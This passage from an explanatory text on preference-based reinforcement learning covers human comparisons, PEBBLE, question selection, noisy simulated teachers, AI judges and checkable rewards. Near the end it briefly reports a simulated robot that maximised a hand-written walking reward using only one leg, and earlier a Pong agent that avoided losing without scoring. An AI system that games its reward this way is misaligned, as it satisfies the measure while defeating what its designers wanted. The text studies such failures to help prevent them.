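2. The system picks pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person chooses the better clip, calls them equal, or says that they can't compare them.
3. The system refits the reward model to all the choices so far, using the Bradley–Terry formula.

People judged less than 1% of what the agent did. They took three to five seconds to judge a typical pair, so a task needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

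| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 each | Close to an agent that received the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Matched or beat an agent that received the game's reward on some games, and never passed the first level of Qbert |
| Backflips by a one-legged robot | 900 | Repeated backflips with upright landings |
| Driving level with other cars in the game Enduro | About 1,300 | Stayed level for much of the time |

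The last two tasks had no reward function to compare with, and the researchers did the judging themselves.

This method reduces how many human judgements the agent needs, but not how much experience. The Enduro driver needed four million frames, or about 3,000 for each comparison. When the researchers replaced the clips with single frames, the agent learned much less from the same number of comparisons.

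People need to keep giving judgements throughout training. When the system collected comparisons only early in training, the reward model wasn't trained on situations that the agent reached later. In the game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies.

### Combining human signals with the task's own reward

If the environment supplies a reward, the person only has to teach what that reward leaves out. The dog's reward for reaching the house already favours the six shortest routes, so if the owner wants one of those, they only have to supply 2.6 bits of information instead of 11.3.

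Human signals can save environment steps in return. Muraleedharan and Anamika (2025), in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a cube. The arm received a reward of 1 for a successful grasp and smaller rewards for getting closer. It could also ask a simulated teacher, whose action then replaced its own. The learner maximised

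$$r_t + \lambda f_t - c\,q_t,$$

where $r_t$ is the environment's reward, $f_t$ is the teacher's feedback, $\lambda$ sets its weight, and $c$ is the cost of asking. The variable $q_t$ is 1 if the arm asked and 0 otherwise. After 50,000 steps, arms without a teacher succeeded in 61% of attempts and arms with one in 100%.

Muraleedharan and Anamika relate this sum to potential-based shaping, which guarantees that the optimal policy stays the same. The formula alone doesn't provide that guarantee, because feedback that isn't a discounted change in potential can still let the agent gain reward by repeating a cycle.

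### PEBBLE: explore first, relabel later

The method of Christiano and colleagues wastes signals at the start, when the agent moves at random and most pairs show two kinds of flailing. It also wastes experience, because its learning algorithms mostly discard old behaviour. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, tackled both problems. With the dog as the learner, the algorithm works like this:

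1. The dog roams without a teacher. Its only reward is for novelty, $r^{\text{int}}(s) = \log \lVert s - s^{k} \rVert$, where $s^{k}$ is the $k$-th nearest of the states in its memory. Familiar places earn little because many past visits lie close by.
2. It stores every move in a memory called a *replay buffer*.
3. After a set number of steps, it selects a batch of pairs of clips from the buffer, and the owner chooses the better clip in each. The dog has been all over the grid by now, so even the first batch can contrast the path with the garden.
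4. It trains a reward model on all the owner's choices so far.
5. It goes back through the buffer and replaces every stored reward with the new model's prediction.
6. It improves its policy using the buffer and keeps walking, storing each new move with its predicted reward.
7. It returns to step 3 until it has used up its budget of questions.

Step 5 matters because early reward models are often wrong. Suppose the first model gives +0.5 for stepping onto G1, and the dog does this 30 times. More choices from the owner then correct the reward to −1, and the dog steps there ten more times. If the old rewards stayed in the buffer, the average for G1 would be +0.125, and the dog would still be learning to like the garden. After relabelling, all 40 visits count as −1, without any extra moves or signals.

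Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE on three simulated walking and running tasks. With 1,400 comparisons, it performed as well as the same learning algorithm given the true reward. The baseline, their own version of Christiano and colleagues' method, received up to 2,100 comparisons and still performed worse than its own learning algorithm given the true reward. On a four-legged walking task, relabelling improved PEBBLE's results substantially, and exploring first improved them further. PEBBLE therefore used fewer signals and steps than the baseline, even counting the 10,000 steps of exploration. The two methods used different learning algorithms, so these results don't isolate the saving in signals.

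The number of comparisons is also still high. Later tests of PEBBLE on robot-arm tasks, such as pressing a button, used 10,000 or 20,000 comparisons. At three to five seconds each, a person would need between 8 and 28 hours to make them.

### Choosing which question to ask

A learner can also reduce the number of human judgements it needs by asking about the pairs it would learn most from. One common method is to choose the pairs whose answers the learner finds hardest to predict. Another is to train several reward models and choose the pairs on which they disagree most.

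Neither rule reliably beats random choice. Christiano and colleagues found that choosing by disagreement did worse than choosing at random on some tasks. In the PEBBLE experiments, both rules beat random choice on the four-legged task but did no better than random on two simpler ones.

One reason is that an answer can be hard to predict because the question is bad. Suppose the dog thinks a garden tile is equally likely to be worth −1 or +1 to its owner. It can ask the owner to compare the walk along the path with one of three other walks. The percentages come from the Bradley–Terry formula with a temperature of 1.

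| The path walk compared with | Owner picks the path, if a tile is worth −1 | Owner picks the path, if a tile is worth +1 | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same walk again | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| A walk through one garden tile | 73% | 27% | 0.16 bits |
| A walk through three garden tiles | 95% | 5% | 0.72 bits |

The dog's overall prediction is 50% for all three questions, so a rule that looks only for unpredictable answers can't tell them apart. The last column comes from *information gain*, which subtracts the uncertainty that the owner would have from the uncertainty that the dog has:

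$$I = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_\omega\big[H(\text{answer} \mid \omega)\big]$$

Here $H$ is uncertainty in bits and $\omega$ is what the owner wants. A question scores well if the dog can't guess the answer but the owner can answer confidently.

In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) compared information gain with *volume removal*, a popular rule for choosing questions that rule out as many candidate reward functions as possible. They proved that two identical clips get the highest possible score under volume removal. In practice, the search usually stops at some other pair, but that pair is often very hard to judge. Their example is a robot that asks whether it should reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. Nobody could see the difference, even though the question splits the range of speeds in half.

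Fifteen people then answered questions about a simulated car and a simulated ball-tossing robot, and 12 did so for a physical robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions chosen by information gain and 15 chosen by volume removal, in random order and without knowing which rule had produced them. People rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three settings (p < 0.005). In both simulations, volume removal produced significantly more pairs that people couldn't tell apart. People also preferred the final behaviour that the robot learned from the information-gain questions (p < 0.05).

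So a question that looks best in theory can be the worst for a person, and accounting for how hard a question is to answer also improves learning. However, the method needs a good model of what people find difficult. The formula above assumes that two walks are hard to compare only when their values are close, but a confusing camera angle can also make them hard to compare.

In *S-EPOA*, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) found the same problem in larger tasks, where people's choices matched the true reward less often as the difference in reward between two clips shrank. They also argue mathematically that choosing pairs by disagreement favours pairs with similar rewards. Their proof assumes that the errors in the two clips' scores are independent. This can't be true of nearly identical clips, which any model would score almost alike, so the argument applies better to clips that look different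 but are about equally good.

To remedy this, they have the agent learn a set of distinct behaviours before the first question, then choose pairs that both cause disagreement and differ in estimated quality. In a test with a simulated teacher, this raised the share of pairs with a clear winner from 33% to 48% for a running robot, but only from 36% to 38% for a four-legged walker.

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) reports a result that seems to conflict with this. On the four-legged task, choosing uncertain pairs worked best even though the simulated teacher called more of those pairs equal. The results may differ because this teacher could answer "equal", which is a correct and useful answer to a close question, whereas the simulated teacher in Mu and colleagues' experiments had to guess. Simulations by Bıyık and colleagues support this explanation, since adding an "about equal"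 option reduced the number of wrong answers.

A teacher can also score whole attempts instead of comparing them in pairs. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) took this approach in *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores*, and their method needed less feedback than learning from pairs. Ten scored attempts imply 45 comparisons, but these contain far less information than 45 separate choices, because a ranking of ten attempts holds at most 21.8 bits. The saving also depends on the teacher using the same standard throughout, which people often fail to do. Liu and colleagues therefore made the learning process less sensitive to unreliable scores.

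### Asking only when progress stalls

The robot arm that learned to pick up a cube used a rule called SPARQ to decide when to request feedback from its teacher. It made a request if its performance had dropped by more than a set amount or had not improved for a set number of steps. It had to wait after each request before making another, and it could not exceed a fixed number of requests.

| When the arm asked | Success rate | Share of the budget used |
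|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0% |
| At every opportunity | 100% | 26.6% |
| At random | 100% | 12.6% |
| When progress stalled (SPARQ) | 100% | 13.2% |

SPARQ and asking at random both used about half as many signals as asking at every opportunity. Asking at random used slightly fewer than SPARQ and succeeded just as often. The experiment shows the arm didn't need constant help, but gives no evidence that waiting for a stall saved signals. Muraleedharan and Anamika think the task was too simple for timing to matter. They argue that SPARQ spreads its questions more evenly, which might tire a person less, but the teacher was a program and the study covered only one task.

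Learning can also stall for reasons that more questions won't fix. If the dog is pacing up and down the path because it misinterprets praise, more praise will keep it pacing.

Bıyık and colleagues give a rule for when to stop asking questions. They subtract a penalty for asking each question from its expected information, and prove that the learner should stop when even the best remaining question has a negative result. Suppose the owner has been asked once, and chose the path over the walk through three garden tiles. The dog is now 95% sure that the owner dislikes the garden, and asking again would add only 0.16 bits. If the penalty for taking up the owner's time is 0.2 bits per question, the dog should stop after the first question. The penalty is hard to set because people don't value their time in bits.

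### Simulated teachers with human failings

Most of the savings above come from experiments with simulated teachers. These programs have access to the true reward, add it up over each clip and choose the clip with the larger total. The learner is built on the assumption that people choose the same way, so it interprets the simulated choices correctly by design. The delivery-game experiments described earlier suggest that people also consider where a clip starts and ends.

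B-Pref is a benchmark that gives simulated teachers some human failings. The chance that a teacher prefers clip $i$ is proportional to

$$\exp\Big(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r_t^i\Big),$$

where $H$ is the length of the clip and $\beta$ is again the teacher's reliability. A short-sighted teacher has $\gamma = 0.9$, so the end of a clip counts for more than its beginning. Other teachers skip pairs in which both clips are poor, call similar clips equal, or give the wrong answer 10% of the time.

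Lee and colleagues found that existing methods coped well with skipped and equal pairs but often did badly when answers were wrong. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives figures for PEBBLE, each averaged over five or ten runs. The maximum walking score is about 1,000.

| Simulated teacher | Walking score | Success at pressing a button |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 877 | 100% |
| Calls similar clips equal | 931 | 100% |
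| Skips pairs of poor clips | 904 | 100% |
| Short-sighted | 763 | 99.8% |
| Wrong 10% of the time | 749 | 93% |
| Wrong 30% of the time | 431 | 22% |

Errors of 10% lowered the walking score by about 15%, and errors of 30% halved it. On the four-legged task, errors of 30% lowered the score by 80%, from 620 to 125.

PEBBLE did this badly even though teachers who were wrong 30% of the time gave twice as many answers as those wrong 10% of the time. This may be because, by the bit-counting formula, an answer with a 30% error rate carries at most 0.12 bits, compared with 0.53 bits at 10%, so the learner would have needed at least four and a half times as many answers.

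Cheng and colleagues' method, RIME, checks each answer against the reward model. It ignores answers that are too unlikely under the model, and reverses those with a probability below about one in a thousand. When 30% of the answers were wrong, this raised the walking score from 431 to 741 and the success rate at pressing the button from 22% to 80%.

These errors are spread evenly across easy and hard questions, which is unlikely with people. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests learners with errors that depend on what the clips show. The harm varied irregularly with the task and the type of error, and methods that handled evenly spread errors did not always handle errors that depended on the clips.

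### The same methods with real people

Christiano and colleagues compared human and simulated teachers. On the robotics tasks, human choices ranged from half as useful as simulated ones to equally useful. On most Atari games, people did about as well as a simulated teacher that gave the same number of answers, or slightly worse, and often did roughly as well as one that gave 40% fewer.

People did better than the simulated teacher on two tasks. In one, the researchers had asked them to prefer clips in which a four-legged robot stood upright, which turned out to be useful guidance. In the other, Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards passing another car, while the game's reward came only after a pass. These comparisons are rough, because each human result comes from a single training run.

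In experiments with real people, the researchers themselves often give the feedback. Lee, Smith and Abbeel trained a PEBBLE agent to do backflips with 50 of their own comparisons, while the earlier study used 900. *STAIR* (2025), another method for learning from comparisons, also relied on its researchers' own judgements of the clips. Such teachers know the task and often know how the learner will use their answers.

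Cheng and colleagues recruited five students with no background in robotics and told them only that the robot should do backflips. Almost 40% of the students' choices conflicted with a reward function that experts had written. RIME learned from 100 of these choices to do several backflips in a row, while PEBBLE did much worse.

That success is surprising. If each choice had an independent 40% chance of being wrong, 100 choices would carry at most 2.9 bits of information. The errors were probably not spread evenly across the pairs. If the students guessed on 80 pairs that were too close to call and were always right on 20 clear ones, the error rate would still be 40%, but the clear pairs alone could supply 20 bits. Some of the "errors" may also have been reasonable opinions about what makes a good backflip.

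### Why fewer signals make interpretation matter more

A learner that asks few questions loses most of the repetition that would expose a wrong answer. For example, three well-chosen yes-or-no questions can identify one of the dog's six shortest routes. If the owner gets each answer wrong 10% of the time, all three are right only 73% of the time. Asking each question five times and taking the majority answer raises this to 97%, but requires 15 answers instead of three.

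Efficient methods can also make misunderstandings worse because they apply each signal more widely. When PEBBLE relabels its buffer, one misinterpreted choice can change the reward for thousands of old moves.

Mu and colleagues' method gets even more training data from each judgement by cutting shorter pieces out of the two clips and assuming that the person's choice applies to them as well. If the owner preferred a walk because it ended at the house, a piece from the middle doesn't show the reason for the choice. The method also lets the reward model label new pairs when it is confident, so a confident mistake can add training data that reinforces it.

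RIME's filter has a similar weakness. If the dog has wrongly concluded that its owner likes the garden, the owner's objections will look like mistakes. RIME might then ignore them or even count them as approval.

### AI judges

A designer can also have another AI system judge the clips. A person writes instructions once, and a language model or a *vision-language model*, which can also process images, compares as many clips as the learner needs. This would replace at least eight hours of human judging for the 10,000 comparisons in the button-pressing task.

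The person still needs to check the judge. Comparing 100 of its choices with their own takes five to eight minutes. If ten differ, the overall disagreement rate is probably between 4% and 16%. The person can't tell from this rate whether the judge's errors are scattered or all in the same direction.

Some questions that are hard for people are also hard for AI judges. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, a vision-language model made most of its mistakes when two clips looked alike or when judging them required a better understanding of images than it had. Researchers therefore still need to choose clear questions when a model does the judging.

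It also moves the ambiguity of human signals into the judge's instructions. "Prefer the better walk" leaves the judge to decide almost everything that the owner would have decided by looking. Better instructions would have to answer questions like these:

| Ambiguity | Question for the dog's judge |
|---|---|
| Conflicting aims | Is a walk that crosses one garden tile and gets home better than a clean walk that stops at P3? |
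| Outcome or decision | Should a sensible move lose marks if it turned out badly? |
| Standard | Should the judge use a fixed standard or reward improvement? |
| Close calls | May the judge answer "equal", or must it choose? |
| Different people | Whose taste counts if two owners disagree? |

Because the answers are written down, the owner can read them, correct them and have the judge compare the old clips again. But a misunderstanding that might have affected only one person's answers on one afternoon can now affect all 10,000.

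In *InterPReT*, Zhu, Oh and Simmons (2026) had 34 people, most with little or no experience of developing AI, teach a simulated racing car to drive. The method combined people's demonstrations with a language model that turned their instructions into the structure of a policy. An instruction such as "try to stay in the middle of the road" doesn't specify how to steer, so the language model had to fill in which measurements of the road mattered and whether each should turn the wheel left or right. The program also described its strategy in plain English, so people could spot a wrong guess and revise their instructions. The method produced policies that drove more reliably than those trained on demonstrations alone. The study didn't use comparisons, but a model acting as a judge could similarly explain how it interprets its instructions.

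### Rewards that a program can check

Some tasks need no human judge because a program can check whether a robot has grasped a cube, whether code passes its tests, or whether the answer to a sum is correct. These checks take no human time, however many attempts the agent makes.

The agent may need more attempts, though, because a check on the final result doesn't guide it along the way. The robot arm without a teacher had automatic rewards for getting closer to the cube and for grasping it, but still failed 39% of the time after 50,000 steps.

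A program that checks the result relies on a definition of success fixed in advance. A sensor on the dog's door would have the same flaw as the original reward for reaching the house, because it would also count walks through the garden as successes.

The PEBBLE experiments include an example of this problem. A simulated two-legged robot earned the maximum score from a hand-written walking reward while using only one leg. The researchers used 200 comparisons to teach it to walk on both legs.
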